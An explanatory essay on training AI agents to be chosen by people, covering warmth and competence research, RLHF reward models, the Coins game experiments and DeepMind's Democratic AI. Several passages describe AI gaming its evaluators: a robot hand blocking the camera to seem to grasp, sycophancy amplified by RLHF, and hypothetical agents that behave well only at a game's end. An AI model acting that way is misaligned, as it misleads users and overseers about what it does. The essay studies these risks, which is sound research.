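# Training AI agents to be chosen by human partners and the risk of performed warmth

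## Being chosen as a training signal, and what performed warmth means

Choice-based training teaches an artificial agent to increase how often people choose to work with it, or how highly they rate it. Developers use versions of it for game-playing agents and for the language models behind chat assistants. The method is attractive because people can often recognise a good partner even when nobody can write a formula for one, but its weakness is that people base their choices on what they can see.

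Suppose a person plays a short game for money with two software agents, one after the other. In each game the person starts with five coins and may give them to the agent. The game triples whatever the agent receives, and the agent then decides how much to send back. Both agents open with the same message: "Glad to be playing with you. Let's both do well out of this." The person hands over all five coins each time. The first agent returns eight of the fifteen, and the second returns none. Someone choosing a future partner from the messages alone would have no reason to prefer either agent, but someone who had seen what each agent returned would choose the first.

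Economists call this kind of game mixed-motive because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Both can gain if the coins change hands, since the game creates ten new ones, but the agent keeps one fewer coin for each one it returns. In such a game, an agent can be friendly without being generous, and an observer can measure its generosity by counting the coins it returns.

The agents are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more frequent. The algorithm works the same way whatever the reward is for. If the reward is the agent's own coins and each game stands alone, the agent learns to keep them. If the reward is one point whenever a person picks the agent, what it learns depends on when the person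 picks it. If the person goes by the agent's message alone, the reward is the same whether the agent shares its coins or keeps them.

### Warmth and competence

According to Fiske, Cuddy and Glick (2007), in *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, people who meet a stranger have to judge at once whether the stranger intends good or ill and whether the stranger is able to carry out that intention. Psychologists call the first judgement warmth and the second competence. In their account, warmth includes friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity, trustworthiness and morality, while competence includes intelligence, skill, creativity and efficacy. Both are perceptions, so a person can judge software to be warm whether or not it has intentions.

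People tend to judge warmth before competence and give it more weight. In one study of 200 trait terms that Fiske and colleagues review, the two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variance in overall evaluations, with a weight of 0.58 for warmth and 0.42 for competence. If these figures for how people judge each other apply even roughly to artificial partners, a reward based on human choices will depend heavily on an early impression of good intent.

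That impression has two parts. Fiske (2018), in *Stereotype Content*, defines warmth as trustworthiness and friendliness, while *Extracting the Evaluations of Stereotypes* separates morality (honest, sincere, trustworthy) from sociability (open, friendly, likeable). In the coin game, the message is mostly evidence of sociability, and the division of the coins is mostly evidence of morality. A questionnaire that asks only how "warm" an agent was combines the two into one number.

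Fiske and colleagues report that people treat warm behaviour as weak evidence of character, because anyone can be warm when the situation calls for it, but treat a single mean or dishonest act as strong evidence. This tendency gives human judges some protection against an agent that is merely pleasant. It probably also means that an agent trained on their judgements gains a good deal by never being visibly unkind, whether or not it is kind.

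The meta-analysis *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025) found that people rate artificial agents as less likeable and less competent than human partners, with small-to-medium differences on both. A developer who wants people to adopt an agent therefore has a reason to make it seem warmer.

Prosocial conduct is the counterpart of perceived warmth. The same meta-analysis defines prosocial behaviour as voluntary action intended to benefit others, whereas *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) defines it as social behaviour that benefits others or society. The second definition is easier to apply to trained agents because an observer can count the coins returned but cannot easily establish intention. In this sense, prosocial conduct means acts that actually benefit the partner or others, whatever impression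 they leave.

### Partner choice

Partner choice is a person's decision to start, continue or refuse an interaction with a given agent. The idea has a long history in biology. *Biological trade and markets* (Hammerstein and Noë, 2016) recounts that the standard models of cooperation used to force two individuals together for repeated rounds, and the problem was how each could keep the other from cheating. But many real organisms can leave a partner, so those that offer the same service compete to be picked. Hammerstein and Noë argue that the mere possibility of choice stabilises many exchanges that would otherwise be open to cheating.

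One of their examples is the Hawaiian bobtail squid, which houses and feeds luminous bacteria in a light organ. The light hides the squid's silhouette from animals below. The squid senses how much light the bacteria give off and eliminates the dark ones, so bacteria keep their place by actually providing light. Peacocks are also subject to partner choice, but the females inspect displays, choosing among males that show off their trains on a display ground.

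The qualities that make a partner worth choosing resemble the two dimensions of social judgement, competence and warmth. *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice* describes the best partners as those most able and most willing to confer benefits, such as hunters who both succeed and share the meat. Ability is close to competence, and willingness is close to warmth. *Why humans might help strangers* adds that helping can leave the helper better off when others observe it and choose the helper for later interactions, even if the original favour is never repaid. This benefit depends on being observed, so help that nobody sees does not bring it.

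Economists would call such a decision a revealed preference, meaning one that people show through a choice with consequences for them, as opposed to a stated preference, which is what they say they like. A player who praises the second agent in a questionnaire loses nothing, while one who signs up for another round with it stands to lose five coins. The possible loss discourages careless or merely polite answers, but it doesn't make the player well informed. Someone who picked the second agent because of its message has revealed a preference for a partner that seemed friendly, which doesn't mean they like losing money.

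### How a judgement becomes a reward

The simplest way to train on choice is to give the agent one point when a person picks it and zero otherwise. This is rarely practical, because learning systems need far more attempts than people are willing to judge. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore trained a second network to predict human judgements and trained the agent to raise the predicted score. Raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked the better one. Feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment was enough for it to solve complex tasks.

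The link between choices and scores is a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. Give each option a score r. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then

P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

where exp(r) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power r. Let A score 2 and B score 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. The model predicts that 73 people in 100 will pick A. Only the difference between the scores matters: scores of 12 and 11 give the same answer, and equal scores give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

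In training, the developer knows the choices and has to work backwards to the scores. If 73 of 100 people pick A, the gap between the two scores that fits best is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. A neural network trained on thousands of comparisons learns to assign scores that fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, and it can then score options that no person has seen.

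The fitted score doesn't record why people chose as they did. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which accounts for lapses of attention but not for a consistent leaning. If raters regularly favour the reply that flatters them, flattery earns a higher r, because the model has fitted their choices correctly. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) similarly argue in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that where raters favour replies that affirm their stance, agreement also earns a higher learned reward.

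Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies this procedure to language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between replies and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards replies that score well. RLHF is now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on text, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

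Lambert thinks much of what RLHF adds is style. He contrasts two replies to a user panicking about a presentation. The blunt one tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The warmer one acknowledges the stress, suggests one practice run and a couple of points to remember, and recommends rest. The replies differ much more in tone than in advice, and a rater who prefers the warmer one does not have to say which difference mattered.

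The last step usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Shapira and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which a reply's new probability is its old probability multiplied by exp(βr), where β is the strength of optimisation, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the starting model writes replies A and B from the example above, which are one point apart, equally often. With β at 1, the trained model writes A about 2.7 times as often as B, a split of 73 to 27 that matches the raters. With β at 3, it writes A about 20 times as often, a split of 95 to 5, so strong optimisation turns a moderate majority preference into a nearly fixed manner.

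### Performed warmth

Performed warmth is behaviour that makes an agent seem warmer without a matching benefit to its partner. The second agent's message is a clear case. In most cases, the agent gives some help, but less than its friendly manner suggests.

Performed warmth need not involve deliberate deception. A liar knows the truth and means to hide it, whereas an algorithm that rewards friendly openings and ignores the coins could produce the second agent without any plan to mislead. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a similar case, in which a robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. OpenAI says that such behaviour tricks the evaluators, but the reward alone is enough to explain it, because the evaluators approved of what looked like a grasp and training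 made that behaviour more frequent. Showing that an agent deceives on purpose requires further evidence about how it arrives at its behaviour.

Ordinary politeness also differs from performed warmth, though the distinction is less clear. "Good morning" and "thank you" are conventions, and most listeners expect nothing in particular from a speaker who uses them. Politeness starts to become performed warmth when it leads the chooser to expect help or fair treatment that they do not receive.

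Warmth can also accompany real help. The first agent in the coin game sent exactly the same message as the second and shared the coins, so the wording alone could not distinguish them. An experimenter can separate the effect of the message from that of the division by varying one at a time. Two groups receive the same division of coins with either a friendly or a flat message, and two more receive the same message with either a fair or a selfish division. If ratings rise with the friendly message but barely change with the division, a reward based on those ratings will teach the agent to send friendly messages. The method is harder to apply to comfort and encouragement, where kind words may themselves be the benefit. In those cases, the researcher needs to measure how the person fared later, since a pleasant exchange and a useful one can get the same rating.

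### The case for training on choice, and the case against

Researchers have proposed optimising agents directly for human preference, and there are two good reasons to consider it. Letting people refuse a partner respects their autonomy, because it gives them a say in the relationship that no designer's score provides. Their choices also reflect qualities that a game score leaves out. Two agents may earn a player the same number of coins, but one may be erratic, block the player's way or be tiresome to play with.

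Human judgement can train an agent better than a hand-written reward function, even on plain physical tasks. OpenAI trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 human comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. Its researchers then spent two hours writing a reward function by hand and got a less elegant flip. DeepMind (2017), which collaborated on the work, adds that a person who gives feedback throughout training can spot and correct undesired behaviour.

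The objection is that training an agent to be chosen rewards whatever the chooser perceives. The robot hand and the backflip came from the same research programme, but evaluators could easily recognise a backflip on video, while the hand's grasp was hard to judge because one camera angle gives little sense of depth. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth. Friendly conduct is often hard to judge too, because its benefit may come after the choice or where the chooser can't see it.

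Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to a 1975 remark about statistical regularities that collapse under pressure for control. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* attributes the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern (1997). In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which optimizing the measure further doesn't help the true goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how often the measure is extremely wrong. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to cases where the measure's error depends on the goal itself.

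Sycophancy is when a language model tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Shapira and colleagues use the word narrowly, for affirming a user's stated or implied view when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. They note that other researchers also count emotional validation and excessive praise, which brings the term close to performed warmth. Training on approval is not the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training. Every base model already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt, before any training on human preferences. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but appeared in every version with later training.

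## The Coins experiments: which learning agents people chose to play with again

Finding out which agents people choose is a natural first step towards training agents to be chosen. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) studied this with 501 participants, four reinforcement learning agents and a small video game called Coins. A journal version with a corrected analysis followed in 2024. The researchers trained the agents on points in the game, not on anyone's opinion of them, so the experiments show what influences people's choices but not what an agent would learn from those choices.

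### The rules of Coins

Two players, each with their own colour, walk around a small room one cell at a time. Coins in either colour appear at random, and a player collects a coin by stepping on it. Under the standard rules, a player gains one point for each coin they collect, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Two of the three studies used shifted rules, which add two points to every payoff so that nobody loses points.

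| Coin collected | Standard rules: collector | Standard rules: other player | Shifted rules: collector | Shifted rules: other player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector's own colour | +1 | 0 | +3 | +2 |
| Other player's colour | +1 | −2 | +3 | 0 |

This makes Coins a mixed-motive game. A player always gains by taking the nearest coin, whatever its colour. But under the standard rules, a coin adds one point to the pair's total if it matches the collector's colour and subtracts one if it doesn't, so two players who take everything end up with a combined score near zero. Their combined score is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone.

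McKee and colleagues introduced the shifted rules because people react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. They say the shift preserves the dilemma, which is true of any coin that somebody was going to collect anyway. A player who loses such a coin to their partner ends up three points worse off under either set of rules. But if the player would never have reached the coin, the partner taking it lowers the player's score by two points under the standard rules and leaves it unchanged under the shifted ones.

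Participants saw the whole room from above. A ticker at the top of the screen listed the last three coins collected, but there was no running score. Participants could therefore easily see an agent cross the room to take their coin, but had to keep count to know how many points they had lost because of the agent over the whole game.

### Four agents

Social Value Orientation is a psychological measure of how much weight someone gives to other people's outcomes relative to their own. McKee and colleagues built it into their agents as an angle, θ. During training, the program replaced the points an agent earned with a weighted sum of both players' points:

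U = (own points × cos θ) + (partner's points × sin θ)

At 0 degrees the cosine is 1 and the sine is 0, so the agent learns from its own points alone. At 45 degrees both are about 0.71, so the partner's points count as much as its own. Suppose an agent takes a coin of its partner's colour under the standard rules. When θ is 0, U is +1, the same as for a coin of its own colour, so the agent has no reason to learn to tell the colours apart. When θ is 45 degrees, U is 0.71 × (1 − 2), or −0.71, compared with +0.71 for a coin of its own colour, so the agent has a reason to leave its partner's coins alone.

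The agents trained by playing against copies of themselves for 50 million steps. The selfish agents (θ = 0) quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to avoid the other player's, and their joint score stayed around zero. The prosocial agents (θ = 45) learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid the other player's, and their joint score rose.

To vary competence separately, the researchers added what game theorists call a trembling hand. After training, a "steady" agent carried out every action it selected, while each action a "trembling" agent selected had a 50% chance of being replaced by a random one. Combining the two settings gave four agents.

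An example with invented numbers shows how each might affect a partner. Suppose six coins of each colour are within reach during a game, and the participant collects every coin of their own colour that the agent doesn't take first.

| Agent | Own coins it collects | Participant's coins it takes | Participant's score, standard rules | Participant's score, shifted rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady prosocial | 6 | 0 | 6 | 30 |
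| Trembling prosocial | 3 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| Steady selfish | 6 | 3 | −3 | 21 |
| Trembling selfish | 3 | 2 | 0 | 18 |

The steady selfish agent leaves the participant three coins of their own, worth three points, and takes three others, which loses the participant six points, for a total of −3. Clumsiness therefore makes a selfish agent less harmful under the standard rules. It can make the agent more harmful under the shifted rules, because the participant earns two points whenever the agent picks up a coin of the agent's own colour, and a clumsy agent picks up fewer of them.

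### What people said and what they chose

In Study 1, 101 participants played under the standard rules and earned ten cents a point. Each person played twelve one-minute games, three with each agent. After each game, they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the agent was on five-point scales. The researchers combined the first two ratings into a warmth score and the last two into a competence score. After every second game, participants also said which of the last two agents they preferred, and by the end each had compared every pair. Study 2 repeated this with 99 people under the shifted rules, at two cents a point.

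These were stated preferences, since participants' answers did not affect whom they played next. Study 3 gave participants an actual choice. Each of 301 people played one game with a randomly assigned agent, under the shifted rules, and rated it. They then learned that there would be one more game, chose whether to play it with the same agent or alone, and played it as they had chosen. The stakes were small, because the average bonus for the whole study was $1.25 and the choice affected only one more minute of play.

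The agents' orientation strongly affected how warm they seemed. Participants rated the prosocial agents 1.77 points warmer than the selfish ones in Study 1 and 1.69 points warmer in Study 2. In Study 3, the prosocial agents averaged 3.14 for warmth and the selfish ones 1.79. The agents had no faces and sent no messages, so participants judged their intentions from how they moved and which coins they took. Steadiness mainly affected perceived competence, raising it by about half a point in the first two studies and by 0.8 in the third.

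Perceived warmth also predicted preference. In Study 3, each additional point of warmth multiplied the odds of choosing to play with the agent again by 2.10 (95% confidence interval 1.69 to 2.65). For a participant who was equally likely to choose either option, one more point of warmth would raise the chance of choosing the agent from 50% to about 68%, and two more points to about 82%. In Studies 1 and 2, where participants stated a preference between two agents, the odds ratios for the difference in warmth were 2.23 and 2.63.

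McKee and colleagues then compared three ways of predicting participants' preferences: from their own scores, from which agents they had played with, and from their ratings of the agents' warmth and competence. The table gives R², where a higher value means a better fit. Study 3 uses a different version of R², so its values are comparable only with each other.

| Study | Participant's score | Which agent it was | Perceived warmth and competence |
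|---|---|---|---|
| 1: stated preference, standard rules | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2: stated preference, shifted rules | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 3: choice to play again, shifted rules | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The ratings gave the best predictions every time, including on a second measure that penalises models for using more predictors. In a Study 3 model that included both score and ratings, an increase of one standard deviation in warmth multiplied the odds of playing again by 2.27, while the same increase in score multiplied them by 1.47.

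The design doesn't quite show that people care more about warmth than about money. Participants never saw their cumulative score during play, so they may have wanted a profitable partner but been unable to tell which one it was. The ratings also had an advantage as predictors, because the same person gave the rating and made the choice within a few minutes. Someone annoyed with an agent for any reason, such as getting stuck behind it, could have rated it as cold and then refused to play with it.

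The rules probably also contributed to the drop in the fit of score from Study 1 to Study 2. Under the shifted rules, an efficient selfish agent adds to its partner's score every time it collects one of its own coins, even if it takes several of the partner's coins along the way. This makes a participant's score a poorer guide to how the agent treated them.

People's ratings of the agents predicted which agent they chose better than the agent's identity did. Identity captures every systematic difference in how the four agents behaved, so some of what drives the choices must come from the person or from the events of a particular game. A reward based on one person's choice would therefore be a noisy signal about the agent, and a developer would need many choices to average out the noise.

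Still, perceived warmth in Coins was closely tied to how the agents actually behaved. The prosocial agents seemed warm because they left other people's coins alone, and an agent without language had few ways to seem kind while being selfish. The result is good evidence that people can recognise considerate behaviour they observe directly, but much weaker evidence about agents that can also talk.

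### Why skill did not help

With warmth held constant, people in Studies 1 and 2 were slightly less likely to prefer an agent they saw as more competent. Each additional point of perceived competence multiplied the odds of preferring an agent by 0.78 in Study 1 and by 0.82 in Study 2. In Study 3, competence had no detectable effect on the choice to play again. McKee and colleagues had expected people to prefer agents that were both warm and competent, and they leave the causes of the result, and how robust it is, to further research.

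One likely explanation is that people value skill only in a partner whose aims are compatible with their own. In the first two studies, participants preferred the trembling selfish agent to the steady selfish one. A selfish agent that wanders at random is less threatening than one that heads straight for the participant's coins. But the statistical model estimated a single effect of competence across all four agents, so it can't show whether skill made the selfish agents less appealing and the prosocial ones more appealing.

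Another possibility is that a weak partner is easy to exploit. One participant wrote of an agent, "I stole some of their coins because it was easy", and added that they felt bad about it. Others reported guilt about agents that had been too nice to them, whereas selfish agents made people angry. McKee and colleagues note that this guilt conflicts with earlier research in which people were keen to exploit benevolent AI. The comments are anecdotal, and someone who feels guilty about exploiting a partner might still want to play with it again.

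Results from purely cooperative games suggest that the conflict of interest is an important part of the explanation. In Overcooked, two players share a kitchen and a single score for the dishes they deliver. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), Strouse, McKee and colleagues trained an agent to play well with a varied population of partners. It scored higher with people than the comparison agents did, and people strongly preferred it. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) also found that preferences followed the score in all but one Overcooked kitchen. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 48 of 66 participants ranked the highest-scoring of three agents first.

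Even in cooperative games, score is not always a good guide to which agents people prefer. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), Siu, Peña and colleagues had 241 people play Hanabi, a card game in which all players win or lose together. The team's final score was a worse predictor of their preferences than several measures of the agent taken without human players, including how varied its actions were and how well it worked with other AI agents.

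Research on human partners offers a broader explanation for the Coins result. *Signaling Benefits of Partner Choice Decisions*, by Dhaliwal, Martin and colleagues, reviews earlier studies in which people chose between a partner more able to help and one more willing to. A sizeable share of participants, sometimes a majority, chose the willing partner even when they knew the able one would probably earn them more. In Coins, an agent's orientation roughly corresponds to willingness, and its steadiness to ability.

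A simple model shows when this choice can be sensible. In each round, a person who helps gives up c and their partner gains b. The partnership then continues with probability p, so it lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average. A cooperative person whose partner keeps helping too earns an average total of (b − c)/(1 − p). Suppose that c is 1, that the able partner gives 5 a round but stays for two rounds on average, and that the willing partner gives 4 and stays for four. The able partner is then worth 2 × (5 − 1) = 8, and the willing one 4 × (4 − 1) = 12. Someone who plans to cheat should choose the able partner instead, because either partner will stop helping after the first round, and in that round the able one gives 5 and the willing one 4.

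Across nine experiments, Dhaliwal and colleagues found that people who chose partners for willingness over ability gained a moral reputation and were more likely to be chosen as partners themselves. The reputation was partly deserved, since those who valued willingness over ability were also more generous in an economic game and scored lower on a measure of manipulativeness.

This theory fits Coins only loosely. Participants in Study 3 were choosing a partner for just one more minute, and no other player was watching. People may still bring habits from longer relationships into a short game. Dhaliwal and colleagues also point out that people often claim to value niceness more than they actually do. That would fit the finding that apparent competence counted against an agent when participants stated a preference but not when they chose a partner for a real game. But Study 3 also differed from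 the other studies in that each participant met only one agent and had nothing to compare it with.

### Using preference as the objective

In their discussion, McKee and colleagues suggest that subjective preferences "may serve as a valuable objective for optimization", but leave testing this to future studies. In a footnote, they warn that the approach carries risk and quote Goodhart's law. They also say that preferences do not solve the problem of aligning AI systems with human values.

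They think measuring preferences is especially useful where objective measures of performance are poorly defined. Yet Goodhart's law would also be hardest to guard against in those settings. In Coins, a researcher can check whether a popular agent is really considerate by counting the coins, but without such a count the researcher may have little besides the preferences to go on.

The practical obstacle to training agents on people's choices is the number of choices needed. Each agent trained for 50 million steps, or 100,000 games of 500 steps, while Study 3 produced 301 choices. Its participants spent an average of 6.2 minutes each and earned about $2.50, including the bonus. At that rate, collecting one choice after each training game would take over 10,000 hours of participants' time and cost about $250,000 for a single agent. Strouse and colleagues had described collecting large amounts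 of human data as "onerous and expensive" even for the simpler task of imitating how people play.

A developer would therefore have to take the reward from a model that predicts whether a person would play again, much as Christiano and colleagues did with their raters' judgements. If people only had to choose after 1% of the games, the developer would need 1,000 choices, which a large online study could collect. But Christiano's raters judged very short clips, so each judgement was about a specific piece of behaviour. A decision to play again covers a whole minute of play and doesn't show which moves the person liked.

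Nobody knows what an agent trained this way would do in Coins, but the rules and the participants' reactions suggest that it would probably first learn to stop taking the participant's coins. Taking them was the most obvious difference between the agents that people liked and those they disliked, and participants could see it happen. To that extent, rewarding an agent for being chosen would teach it real consideration.

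With further training, the agent might learn to be easy to exploit. In the earlier example, with six coins of each colour and the standard rules, each player earns six points if both keep to their own colour. If the agent instead lets the participant take every coin, the participant earns 12 points and the agent loses 12. The participant might well choose such a partner again, unless guilt stopped them. Because the participant does benefit, this would not be performed warmth. But the pair's total would fall from 12 points to zero, and if the agent were playing for someone else, that person would bear the loss.

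The agent might also learn to do very little as a safe way to seem kind. A model of the chooser fitted to the data from Study 3 would be based on only four kinds of agent, all of which moved around and collected coins. If it mainly predicted that people reject agents that take their coins, it could give a high score to an agent that stands in a corner and takes nothing. Under the shifted rules, that agent's partner would miss out on two points for each coin the agent failed to collect. People might get bored and leave, but the model would reflect this only if the developer kept collecting new choices as the agent changed.

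Timing is another possible shortcut. The ticker showed only the last three coins, and participants gave their ratings after the game. If people give more weight to the end of a game than to the beginning, an agent could take coins early and behave well in the final seconds. Of the behaviours described here, this comes closest to performed warmth, because the participant would be choosing a partner based on conduct that did not represent the whole game. A running score on the screen would make this strategy harder to use.

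### Later work on choosing and training

No published experiment appears to have trained a game-playing agent on people's decisions to play with it again, though the search for one was limited. Researchers have continued to ask people about their partners, but mostly to evaluate agents after training. For example, the 73 participants in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) rated whether an Overcooked agent adapted to them, got in their way or was frustrating to play with. Siu and colleagues come closer, suggesting that the features they found to predict preference may in future help shape the reward.

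The most similar work is *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (2023), in which an agent learns its reward from a human teammate's feedback on pairs of recorded behaviours. As in Coins, the human both plays with the agent and judges it. However, the two players always receive identical payoffs, so the agent can't gain at its teammate's expense and would have no selfish conduct to hide behind a friendly manner.

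Researchers have used partner choice in training for longer with artificial choosers than with human ones. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), learning agents picked a partner before each round of a dilemma game, so an agent that exploited others risked being excluded from later rounds. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) reports that, in recent simulations, letting agents learn whom to play with was enough for cooperation to emerge, and describes mathematically how selection changes the rewards they learn from.

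Artificial choosers avoid the problem of scale because they can make as many choices as training requires, but they choose on a different basis from people. The agents in the 2019 study received no reward for selecting a partner as such, and had to learn whom to select from the points they earned in play. Being chosen therefore depended much more closely on a partner's actual conduct than it does when people choose by impression. To find out what agents would learn from human choosers, researchers have to include human judgements in the training signal, as the developers of Democratic AI did when they trained a rule for redistributing money to win people's votes.

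## Democratic AI: a redistribution rule trained to win human votes

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), a team mainly from DeepMind, trained an AI system to find a rule for sharing out money that people would vote for. Economists call such a rule a mechanism. People played an investment game under two different rules and voted for the one they wanted to play under again. The researchers hoped that training on these votes would mean AI developers didn't have to decide for everyone else what counts as fair.

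### The investment game

Four players play ten rounds together. In each round, one of them, called the head player, receives ten coins. The other three, the tail players, each receive two, four, six, eight or ten coins, and the amounts stay the same throughout. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60%, and the mechanism then divides all of it among the players.

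Koster and colleagues compared their AI-designed rule with three established ones. The strict egalitarian rule splits the fund equally. The libertarian rule pays each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so giving four coins out of four counts as much as giving ten out of ten.

Suppose the head player contributes five of their ten coins and each tail player contributes all four of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the three rules divide it as follows.

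| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Each rule has a drawback. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin they contribute, so each player does better by keeping their coins. The libertarian rule makes contributing profitable but preserves the head player's advantage. The liberal egalitarian rule can leave the head player worse off for contributing. If all four players in the example contribute everything, the fund pays each player 8.8 coins, which is less than the ten the head player put in.

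The behaviour of 756 players fitted this analysis. Contributions fell over the ten rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players in unequal games learned to contribute more, but head players did not.

### Training on simulated voters

Training the mechanism on live players would have been too slow and expensive, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players by training neural networks on about 4,000 sets of data from people who had played pilot versions of the game. Each network received all four players' endowments, latest contributions and payouts, and predicted how many coins one of the players would contribute next. The researchers checked the predictions against the play of 384 new people.

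The simulated players also needed a way to vote. In the pilot games, the best predictor of a person's vote was their relative payout, which is the payout divided by the endowment. Let R be a player's relative payout added up over ten rounds. The probability that a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B is then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (RA − RB)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with 1.4 times the relative payout as the score. If rule A pays a player one round's endowment more than the other rule over the whole game, the player has an 80% chance of voting for A. That takes ten extra coins for the head player but only four for a tail player who receives four a round, so an extra coin wins more support from a poorer player.

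The mechanism was another neural network. It received the players' endowments and their contributions in the current round, and output four shares that added up to one. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train it to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among many hand-designed rules. Training used 10,000 updates with 2,048 votes each, or about 20 million votes, compared with the 301 partner choices in Study 3 of Coins. The researchers then tested the mechanism on new people, added their data to the training set and repeated the process.

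### How people voted

In the final experiments, each group first played ten practice rounds with an equal split and then ten rounds under each of two rival rules. The players then voted for one of the two rules and played four more rounds for money. Each rule's chance of being used in these rounds equaled its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference. The votes were therefore revealed preferences, though only four rounds depended on them.

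| Rival rule | Votes for the AI-designed rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |

The narrowest win, over the liberal egalitarian rule, may have been with 54% of the votes instead of 55%. A table in the preprint of *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) breaks down the votes in that matchup by endowment, and its rows add up to the same 951 winning votes but out of a total of 1,768.

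The AI-designed rule was broadly liberal egalitarian, because it paid people according to the fraction of their endowment they contributed. But it paid almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of their endowment. It compensated people for starting with less while penalising free riders, who take from the fund without contributing much. When all players started with the same amount, it paid generous contributors more than their contributions had earned. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this helped players learn faster that contributing was worthwhile.

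People trained for the same task were less successful. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 former players, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In games where the head player had ten coins and the others four, 62% of voters preferred the AI-designed rule to the human referee. The human referees were more reluctant than the AI to give the head player a low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. However, they had practised on only a few games, compared with millions for the AI system.

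### Why there was little room for performed warmth

The mechanism could do little to seem generous without paying people. It could not send messages, and it only divided a fund that it had to pay out in full. After each round, players saw what everyone had contributed, what an equal split would have paid, what the mechanism paid instead and how much each player ended up with, which was much more information than players in Coins had.

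The players voted after seeing these results, and they knew the two rules only as referees A and B. In a questionnaire after the vote, the strongest predictor of a player's choice was which referee they thought would leave them personally better off. Giving players little early and more at the end was a possible shortcut in Coins, but it would not have helped the mechanism during training, because the simulated voters weighted payouts from all ten rounds equally.

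Even so, Koster and colleagues found that payouts and total contributions did not fully explain why people voted for the AI-designed rule over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. Players rated the AI-designed rule as more transparent and predictable than the strict egalitarian one, although an equal split is about as predictable as a rule can be. Training could not have optimized for such impressions, because the simulated voters responded only to payouts.

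The mechanism also differed from a partner such as an agent in Coins because it had no coins of its own, so it never had to choose between its own gain and someone else's. The experiments are good evidence that training on votes can produce a popular way of dividing money among other people, but much weaker evidence that being chosen would make an agent generous at its own expense.

### The majority objection

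A rule trained to win votes could please most people by taking from the rest. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, which political theorists call the tyranny of the majority, but argue that it is less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumber the advantaged one, as they do in real income distributions. For other uses, they suggest building protections for minorities into the training objective, much as laws protect minorities in a democracy.

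The head player also had some protection within the game because they could stop contributing. The researchers showed this by training a second mechanism on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings. In unequal games, this mechanism paid mainly the tail players. When real people played under it, the head players soon stopped contributing and the whole group earned less. Of 736 people who played under both mechanisms, 57% preferred the original.

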